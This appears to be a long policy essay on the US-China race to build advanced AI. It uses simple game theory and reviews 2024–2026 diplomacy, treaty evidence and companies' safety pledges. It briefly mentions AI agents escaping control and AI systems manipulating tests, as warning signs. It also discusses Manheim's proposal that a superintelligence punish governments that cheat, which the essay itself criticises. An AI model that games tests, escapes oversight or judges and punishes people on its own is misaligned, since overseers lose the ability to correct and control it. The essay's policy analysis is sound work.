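Two states each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or to race. Their payoffs are made-up numbers for how much each state values the result. If both restrain, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 because it gains a commanding lead, and its rival gets 0. If both race, neither gains much of a lead and each gets 1. If either state races, there is also a probability *r* of an accident, such as loss of control, that lowers both states' payoffs by 10, even if only one of them raced.

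| Outcome for one state | Expected value | If *r* = 5% | If *r* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 − 10*r* | 3.5 | 1 |
| Its rival races alone | 0 − 10*r* | −0.5 | −3 |
| Both race | 1 − 10*r* | 0.5 | −2 |

If its rival races, a state always does better by racing too, because restraint lowers its payoff by 1 and leaves the risk of an accident unchanged. If its rival restrains itself, the state does better by racing only when 4 − 10*r* is greater than 3, or when *r* is below 10%.

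If the risk is below 10%, then, each state should race whatever it expects the other to do. At a risk of 5%, both race and each ends up with 0.5, when it could have had 3 if both had restrained themselves. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because the two states would gain by restraining themselves together, but each would gain even more by cheating.

When the risk is above 10%, a state that expects its rival to restrain itself wants to do the same, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because a state that stops alone faces the same danger and falls behind. At a risk of 30%, both states could stay stuck racing, with a payoff of −2 each.

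Which of these happens depends on trust. If a state thinks its rival will restrain itself with probability *q*, restraint is the better choice when *q* is greater than 1 ÷ (10*r*). A government that thinks the risk *r* is high therefore needs much less trust in its rival than one that thinks it is low. At a risk of 15% it has to be 67% confident that its rival will restrain itself, compared with 50% at a risk of 20% and 20% at a risk of 50%.

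Each government acts on its own estimate of the risk, so one optimistic government is enough to start a race. Suppose Chinese leaders put the risk at 30% and American leaders put it at 5%. The Americans will race whatever China does. If the Chinese know this, they will race too, even though they think racing will probably leave both countries worse off.

Two worried governments can also race by mistake. Suppose both put the risk at 20%, but each thinks there is only a 40% chance that the other is worried enough to stop. If each needs that chance to be at least 50% before it will stop, both will race. An honest conversation could prevent this if each had a way to show that it meant what it said.

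### How far to trust the game

The 10% threshold depends entirely on the made-up numbers. It equals the extra gain from racing alone (here 1) divided by the loss from an accident (here 10). If the loss is 100, the threshold falls to 1%, which is roughly the view of people who fear extinction. If the loss stays at 10 but racing alone is worth 8 instead of 4, the threshold rises to 50%. Two governments could agree on the risk and still disagree about whether to race, because one cares more about winning.

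The game also treats the two states as equals, although Trump puts the American lead at a year or more. A leading state would be harder to persuade to stop, even if it were just as worried about the risk. Suppose it gets 3.5 when both race, since it expects to stay ahead. At a risk of 20%, it would need to be 78% confident that its rival would also stop, compared with 50% for a state that gets 1.

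A second racer may make an accident more likely, because both states then hurry. If the risk is 5% with one racer and 20% with two, a state whose rival is already racing does better by staying out (−0.5) than by joining in (−1). Each state then wants to be the only racer, and the best way to achieve that is to convince the other that it will never stop. Trump's statement that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" would make sense as a move in such a game, but it would be dangerous if Xi made the same move.

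Restraint is easier to sustain because governments deal with each other repeatedly. Leaving accidents aside, a state that cheats gets 4 instead of 3 in one round, but if its rival responds by racing from then on, it gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of another round is below one in three. The chance is much higher than that in an ordinary trade rivalry, so the threat of renewed racing can deter both sides from cheating. But the chance of another round may be close to zero if whoever builds superintelligence first can end the contest.

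Real governments also have more options than racing or stopping. They decide how much care to require, and companies make many of the decisions for them. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, studies the choice of how much care to take, using a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. The winner's level of safety, from 0 to 1, is the chance that its AI does no harm. Enmity between the teams also ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own, and at 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

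When two teams know each other's abilities, the leader can choose a level of safety up to its lead divided by the enmity. If it took more care than that, the other team would prefer to cut its own safety and overtake. Suppose the leader could go 30% of the way to full safety and stay ahead even if the other team took no precautions. With an enmity of 1, the leader stops there, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With an enmity of 0.5, it can go 60% of the way, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. With an enmity of 0.3 or below, it can be completely safe.

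This supports part of the American argument, since a large lead does leave room for safety. But it also means that a government can make its own lead safer by becoming less threatening to its rival. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information tends to make the race more dangerous, because a team that learns its rival is close behind takes less care. The teams in their model have no way to agree to stop, however, and information about capabilities is different from proof that a rival is keeping an agreement. The finding is therefore a reason for states to be careful about which facts they exchange, not a reason to avoid inspections.

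### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed most easily where neither had much to gain by racing. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It is hard to see what either country would have gained by handing that decision to a machine. The agreement shows that rivals can agree on a narrow danger, but it is weak evidence that they would give up something they want.

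Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced a friendlier relationship but only a promise of talks on AI. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the visit with bringing AI into a more practical strategic dialogue, whereas DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels uncertain. One source of distrust was a White House memo by Kratsios, which had accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

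China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, during the eighth round of trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Economic officials are therefore in charge of a subject that is partly about security. They have met often and can trade concessions, but they may be tempted to treat AI safety as another bargaining chip.

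Days later, at the summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue in November. Their written accounts were similar, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the article, asked how the text would define an incident and who would staff each end of the channel. A stolen model, an intrusion by an AI agent and a market crash could all qualify. Without a definition, a government that stayed silent about an escape could say it had broken no promise.

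Trump limited the agreement almost as soon as he had made it. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to AP, and he accused China of wanting to stop American progress. Three days later he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). In the game, a leader who sees every proposal for restraint as a trick has a very low *q* and will keep racing even at a high risk.

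Bessent was more encouraging. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November he said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems while they kept competing.

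Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American limits on remote access to chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to the Chinese readout, both sides pledged to cooperate more on AI, but the meeting produced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported.

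Bessent then announced on television that the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The Chinese foreign ministry spoke only of keeping AI under human control in general.

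| Date | What both governments agreed | What they only discussed, or one side reported |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | The need for prudence with other military AI |
| May 2026 | A "constructive relationship of strategic stability" | AI risks, and a dialogue to follow |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents; another round of dialogue in November | What the channel would cover in practice |
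| November 2026 | No major new commitment on AI | Closer cooperation on AI (Chinese readout); people involved in all military decisions (Bessent); an exchange of testing practices (Bessent's expectation) |

The two governments scheduled the second round of the dialogue for 27 November, United Daily News reported. In early December it was still unclear what, if anything, that round had produced. Three days before the round, Gilad Abiri (2026) suggested in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a significant step, because a shared requirement would oblige both governments to change how their companies behave. If they only exchange testing practices, each learns how the other tests but can ignore what it learns.

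The leaders' next chance to talk is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump says Xi will attend (AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). The American hosts plan to discuss deregulation, energy security and new technologies (Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația de a participa*, 2026), which leaves little room for common limits on AI. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported that the United States had cut the agenda back and saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two presidents to meet. AI may not get much of their time, because they also have a trade truce to extend before it expires on 10 January (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

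Nothing in this record commits either country to slow down. The September agreement is still useful, because two states that keep racing gain by avoiding a war over an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, points out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not a deliberate attack. The channel could help with that, and the dialogue could bring the two governments' estimates of *r* closer together. But both give each side little reason to believe that the other will restrain its developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

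### Shared warning signs

If trust is so scarce, it may be easier to change the payoffs. In the game, any penalty of more than 1 for racing alone would make it better to match a rival's restraint than to exploit it, even with no risk of an accident. The penalty has to be larger if a cheat might escape it, and with a 30% chance of getting caught, it has to exceed about 3.3.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, accepts that nobody can verify an agreement perfectly. Wagman aims to make cheating easy enough to detect, and the consequences serious enough, that keeping the agreement is the better strategy. Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. The task force publicly lists countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then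 treat business from those countries with more suspicion. A government therefore has a reason to comply even if it trusts none of the other members.

Wagman would have the United States and China agree in advance on signs that a catastrophe is getting closer, and on which development steps they would slow or pause if those signs appeared before safeguards were ready. They would not negotiate a speed limit or shared values. The signs might include AI doing much more AI research by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, an unusual jump in computing power use, or working methods that make it harder for people to see what a system is doing.

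In the game, a mutual promise to stop if warning signs appear might appeal even to an optimistic government. A government that puts the risk at 5% will not stop today, but it also expects that the signs will never appear, so it expects to give up little by making the promise. If they do appear, its estimate might jump to 30%. It would then need to be only 33% confident that its rival would stop too, and the earlier promise would give it some grounds for that confidence.

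The main difficulty is that the two sides have to agree that a sign has appeared when agreeing would require them to give up the most. Outsiders can fairly easily measure a rise in computing power, but attempts to manipulate a test show up in records that companies keep. The leader would have reason to call the evidence unclear, while a trailing rival would have reason to overstate the danger. States could reduce these disputes by choosing a few measurable signs, but they would then miss the dangers that are hardest to measure.

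### Punishment by the AI itself

In contrast, Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, looks to superintelligence itself for a punishment that no government could escape. A state that broke an agreement and built a friendly superintelligence could gain enormously, but a superintelligence that shared human values would understand treachery and could act on it. Manheim therefore wants companies and countries to declare publicly that cheats should lose more than they gained. The declaration would probably end up in the AI's training data, so anyone thinking of cheating would have to worry that their own creation would refuse to reward them, or would punish them.

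In the game, suppose the AI might cut the cheater's payoff from 4 to 1. Cheating would no longer be worthwhile once the chance of this was above one in three, even with no risk of an accident. An advantage of this idea is that it needs no inspectors. It would supplement other agreements, not replace them.

The proposal depends on a government that breaks the agreement building an AI that cares about fairness to others. A government racing for power would more likely try to build one that obeyed it. Manheim concedes that this is possible, but thinks it would be disastrous for the builders because nobody could trust such a system. A government reckless enough to break the agreement may disagree. The proposal would also have a superintelligence judge and punish governments, which is close to what supporters of human control want to prevent.

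### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence that needs no agreement. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta. They argue that a major power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival use it to dominate them. Spies could tamper with a training run, hackers could attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and as a last resort the military could bomb the data centre. Each side knows that the other can do this, so neither makes an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

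If sabotage reduces a lone racer's payoff from 4 to 1, racing is no longer the better choice once sabotage has more than a one-in-three chance of success. Unlike appeals to shared risk, the threat of sabotage works even on a government that sees no danger in AI itself. Strikes under MIRI's draft treaty would require the attacker to give reasons and conditions for stopping, but sabotage of this kind would not.

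The analogy with nuclear weapons is weakest on timing. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and states deter it by threatening to retaliate afterwards. With AI, a state would have to strike before its rival succeeded, using intelligence about a project whose purpose might be unclear. There is no obvious point at which ordinary AI development becomes a bid for dominance, so a government could wait too long for deterrence to work, or strike too early and attack a nuclear power over a training run that might have been harmless.

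Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states make clear in advance what they would attack and how they might escalate, and build large data centres away from cities. These steps would reduce the danger of a wider war, but a state that expects sabotage also has a reason to hide its chips or spread them over many sites. An accident, such as a failed training run or an escaped agent, could also look like an attack. An incident channel would be most valuable in such cases, although a government that had sabotaged its rival could use it to deny responsibility.

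### Conditions on market access

The other way to change the incentives is Macron's proposal to make market access conditional on the Paris Call's principles. A coalition of middle powers could close its markets to companies that refused independent tests or hid serious incidents. The coalition would not need permission from Washington or Beijing, and its members would not have to trust either government. The European Union can already legally restrict the sale of models that break its own rules.

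How well conditional market access works depends on what the coalition asks for. A company that earns $50 billion a year, 30% of it in the coalition's countries, would lose $15 billion a year by refusing the coalition's terms. To avoid that loss, it would surely accept independent tests that cost $200 million, but it would not stop developing frontier AI if its investors thought that winning the race was worth trillions. Market access is therefore a promising way to enforce testing standards but a poor way to enforce a halt. It also gives the coalition little influence over models that a company uses only internally, government projects, or models whose weights anyone can download.

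Retaliation is the most serious obstacle. The US government already objects to foreign pressure on its technology companies, and it could respond with tariffs or cut off access to American models, as it briefly did with Anthropic's in June. The ban would also hurt the coalition's own businesses, which would lose tools that competitors elsewhere still had. The middle powers would then face their own prisoner's dilemma, because each would be tempted to keep buying while the others enforced the rule.

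They do have one source of leverage beyond access to their markets. ASML is based in the Netherlands, which signed the Paris Call. A coalition that withheld ASML's chip-making machines, and the servicing they need, could slow both American and Chinese developers, even on projects they never meant to sell. But chips already in data centres would keep working for years, and the coalition would antagonise both China and the United States, which protects most of the coalition's members militarily.

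## Do international agreements change behaviour?

Even if enough governments signed an agreement on frontier AI, they and their companies might not change their behaviour much. Governments have concluded more than 250,000 treaties, but researchers have measured the effects of very few. The broadest synthesis of those measurements is Hoffman, Baral and colleagues' *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). Its results give supporters of an AI treaty good reason to worry, but they are easy to overstate.

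### What studies of treaties have found

Hoffman and colleagues pooled studies of treaties, as medical researchers pool trials of the same drug. They searched about 24,000 records for studies that measured the effect of a treaty among more than two countries, and found 224. They could combine the results of 82, which covered 53 treaties. Because one study might measure trade and another child labour, they converted every result to a common scale by dividing the estimated effect by its uncertainty.

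The researchers found that treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their negotiators wanted, but they found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. Some treaties were associated with worse outcomes. For example, countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child tended to see more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments join such treaties for the diplomatic rewards and expect few consequences for breaking them.

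The team also compared four features of treaties: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency, and enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Trade treaties worked with or without enforcement, as Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, perhaps because a country that raises its tariffs can expect its partners to do the same. Treaties negotiated by a handful of countries also seemed to do better than those negotiated by hundreds.

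These findings count against much of what governments have proposed for AI, which relies on reports, shared tests and expert panels. They are more favourable to a deal between the United States and China that includes penalties. But oversight in a human rights treaty usually means a committee that reads governments' own reports, so the finding on oversight is weak evidence about inspectors who re-run part of a training run.

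### Why the results are hard to interpret

States choose which treaties to join, so members differ from non-members before they sign, which makes a treaty's effect hard to measure. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates this with three kinds of government that join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The first never wanted a bomb. The second wants one but joins under pressure from its allies, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then hold it back. In the third, new leaders regret that their predecessors joined but are afraid to leave. The treaty changes nothing in the first case and a great deal in the other two, yet all three look the same in the data. Governments that want a bomb also have strong reasons to hide that fact.

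In *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016) re-ran 94 statistical models from 16 studies and found that belonging to the world trade system had a "significant" effect on 34% of outcomes that have little or no theoretical connection with it. By the usual standard, chance alone would produce about 5%. Some of the apparent success of trade treaties may therefore come from differences between the countries that join them and those that don't.

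Selection could also explain the result on enforcement, since states most readily accept penalties for promises they already mean to keep. Hoffman's team also found larger effects when researchers measured them at signing rather than after a treaty entered into force. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave. Alternatively, governments may tend to sign when they have already decided to change.

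A treaty that attracts states that would have behaved well anyway can also restrain its members, as Simmons and Hopkins argue in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, whose work CSIS describes, tried to measure the restraint separately. They paired NPT members with non-members that had seemed about as likely to join in a given year. They estimated the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons that year at 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members. If those rates held for 20 years, about 20% of members and 75% of non-members would do so at some point.

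That would be a very large effect for a security treaty. However, the comparison may not account for the most important difference between states, which is whether they secretly want nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed 13 statistical studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

Averages are also a poor guide to treaties against rare disasters. Suppose a treaty halves the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for 50 years is 61% without the treaty and 78% with it, so 50 years without a catastrophe would be very little evidence that the treaty worked. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties outside trade and finance have either failed or had too little rigorous study. The lack of a measured effect is therefore weak evidence that security treaties had no effect.

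### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the usual example of a treaty that worked. Its members have phased out 98% of these chemicals, according to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*.

The Montreal Protocol put non-members at a disadvantage, because members stopped trading the controlled chemicals with them. From 1991, a fund financed by richer countries covered much of the cost to developing countries, which also had ten extra years to comply. Companies could also make substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs (the main chemicals concerned), came out in favour of international limits in 1986, a year before the treaty. Since all three conditions were present, nobody can say how well the treaty would have worked with only one or two.

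Negotiators could copy the fund and apply similar trade rules to advanced chips. But a refrigerator with a different coolant keeps food just as cold, while a country that gave up frontier models for specialised ones might lose much of the commercial and military advantage it wanted.

Violations of the CFC ban also leave evidence in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one CFC were rising, eight years after production should have ended worldwide, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They could do this without entering a factory, but a secret AI training run leaves no such evidence in the air.

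### The Biological Weapons Convention

In 1972 states agreed to ban biological weapons, but the treaty did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union was among the first to sign, and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and Russia admitted to it in 1992.

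Here a promise without inspection did not stop a state that wanted the weapons. Inspection might not have worked either, since a laboratory can use the same equipment for vaccines and weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose company secrets. AI developers are likely to make the same objections.

Frontier AI should be easier to inspect than biological weapons in one respect, because training a leading model still takes thousands of advanced chips, while a biological weapons laboratory can fit into an ordinary building. But states will probably find frontier AI harder to give up. The United States had abandoned its biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, partly because it saw little military use for them, and most other members never had any. Their compliance is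 therefore weak evidence of how states would treat a ban on something they badly want.

### Nuclear safeguards

Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted IAEA inspections, but the inspectors checked only the material and buildings it had declared. They did not discover the extent of its weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first nuclear test.

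The IAEA then changed its practice. Between 1991 and 1993 its board affirmed that inspectors must also look for material a state has not declared. In 1992, inspectors' samples from North Korea contradicted that country's account of how much plutonium it had made. But other states did not stop North Korea, which left the treaty and, in 2006, tested a bomb.

An AI inspectorate could improve in the same way if its first failure was small enough to learn from. But the computation needed for a given AI ability may fall by two-thirds every year, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller amounts. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as enough for a bomb, and that figure has stayed useful for decades. If it fell at the same rate, inspectors would be looking for about 100 grams after five years.

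### The talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva under a treaty on especially harmful conventional weapons to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human input. In a committee of the UN General Assembly in October 2026, 163 states called for negotiations on an agreement, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating binding rules at a review conference in Geneva the next month.

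The Geneva talks work by consensus, and the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". A group of experts now has two years to prepare a text and recommend whether it should be binding. If the experts take the full two years, governments will have talked for 14 years before deciding whether to make law.

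In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners blame states that used the consensus rule to block progress. Governments could instead negotiate in a forum that allows votes, as they did on landmines and nuclear weapons, but the leading powers might again ignore the resulting treaty.

The comparison with AI is closest on procedure, because any G20 or UN text that needs American and Chinese consent could end the same way. The comparison is weaker on motives, since no government wants an AI system that escapes everyone's control. But governments do want the powerful models that might lead to such a system, so this difference helps only if they take the risk seriously.

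### Have AI companies kept their promises?

In 2023 the White House obtained eight promises from AI companies, on matters such as testing models, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence that the companies had kept these promises by the end of 2024. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out how a company will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the texts of the twelve frameworks then available against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades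 the companies' safety practices more broadly.

| Study | What the researchers assessed | Criteria | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence that 16 companies kept their 2023 promises | 30 yes-or-no indicators | Average 53%, from OpenAI's 83% to Apple's 13% |
| Stelling and colleagues | The texts of 12 safety frameworks | 65 weighted criteria | Median 18%, from Anthropic's 34% to Cohere's 8% |
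| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices at nine companies up to 3 June 2026 | 37 indicators, graded by seven reviewers | Anthropic C+; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral F |

Companies scored worst on their 2023 promise to protect model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had shared non-public information with the government. Some high scores mean little. For example, companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-made images and sound, partly because several made neither and passed automatically.

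A company could score low without breaking its promise, because the companies had not agreed to publish most of this evidence and keeping security details secret can be sensible. High scores may also reflect practices that companies already had before they signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight about 45%. Wang and colleagues think the early signatories' existing practices probably suited the promises better, which is the selection problem again. They recommend more precise promises and public progress reports after, for example, six months.

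The Seoul promise is easier to check, since a company has either published a framework or not. The companies had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish one. That month, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the sixteen had not met every part of their promise. Twelve companies eventually published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not, including the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute reports that these two still had no framework on record in June 2026.

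Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute campaigns for strict limits on AI and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, which businesses can fit with their own safety controls. That is a fair objection to a grade, but it does not explain why a document is missing.

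Even the published frameworks leave companies a lot of freedom. Stelling and colleagues found that most use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so not knowing what to write doesn't fully explain the low scores.

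Governments did no better between the Seoul and Paris summits. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals for shared risk thresholds ready for Paris, but the Paris declaration contained none, so companies continued to set their own. The governments' testing institutes kept meeting even after the summits' focus changed, but this was the form of cooperation that required the least from governments.

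### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people understood this as a promise to pause if necessary. Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue strongly that they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before such trials ended. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. Third, one company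 might not be able to provide the strongest safeguards alone.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned some of its planned stricter ones into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months. An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

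Williams and Freund noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive measures or a pause. Williams and Freund preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept, but they feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse. By June, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, according to the Future of Life Institute.

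The policy did change Anthropic's behaviour where the burden was bearable. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, and it put the resulting safeguards into use in May 2025. But the company dropped its promise to pause before it had to carry it out, as the game between two racing states would predict. Supporters of a treaty can reasonably argue that this shows why restraint has to be mutual, though it leaves open whether governments would keep a mutual promise under the same pressure.

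### Can weak agreements grow into binding ones?

Supporters of weak agreements reply that people should judge such agreements by what comes later. Officials who meet regularly learn whom to call, agree on terms and set up institutions that a later binding agreement can use. The ozone treaty began this way. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised to do research and exchange information but set no limit on any chemical. Two years later, in Montreal, they agreed to halve their use of CFCs, and they later decided to end it.

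The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have built habits too. Human Rights Watch says that after more than a decade, governments have clarified the main issues and identified what a treaty needs to contain. They still have no binding rules. The amount of preparation does not explain why the ozone talks produced such rules and the weapons talks have not. In the 1980s the United States, a leading producer of CFCs, pushed for limits on them, and scientists had just discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The United States and Russia resist binding rules on autonomous weapons.

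Voluntary safety frameworks for AI are already a partial success of the first kind. They helped shape laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, according to Anthropic and to Williams and Freund. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

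Under these laws, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to write a vaguer one. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a breach in California is still legally unclear. The laws are also domestic, so they create no duty to other states. The United States supported moving from non-binding promises to binding international limits on ozone-depleting substances, but its federal government opposes doing the same for AI.
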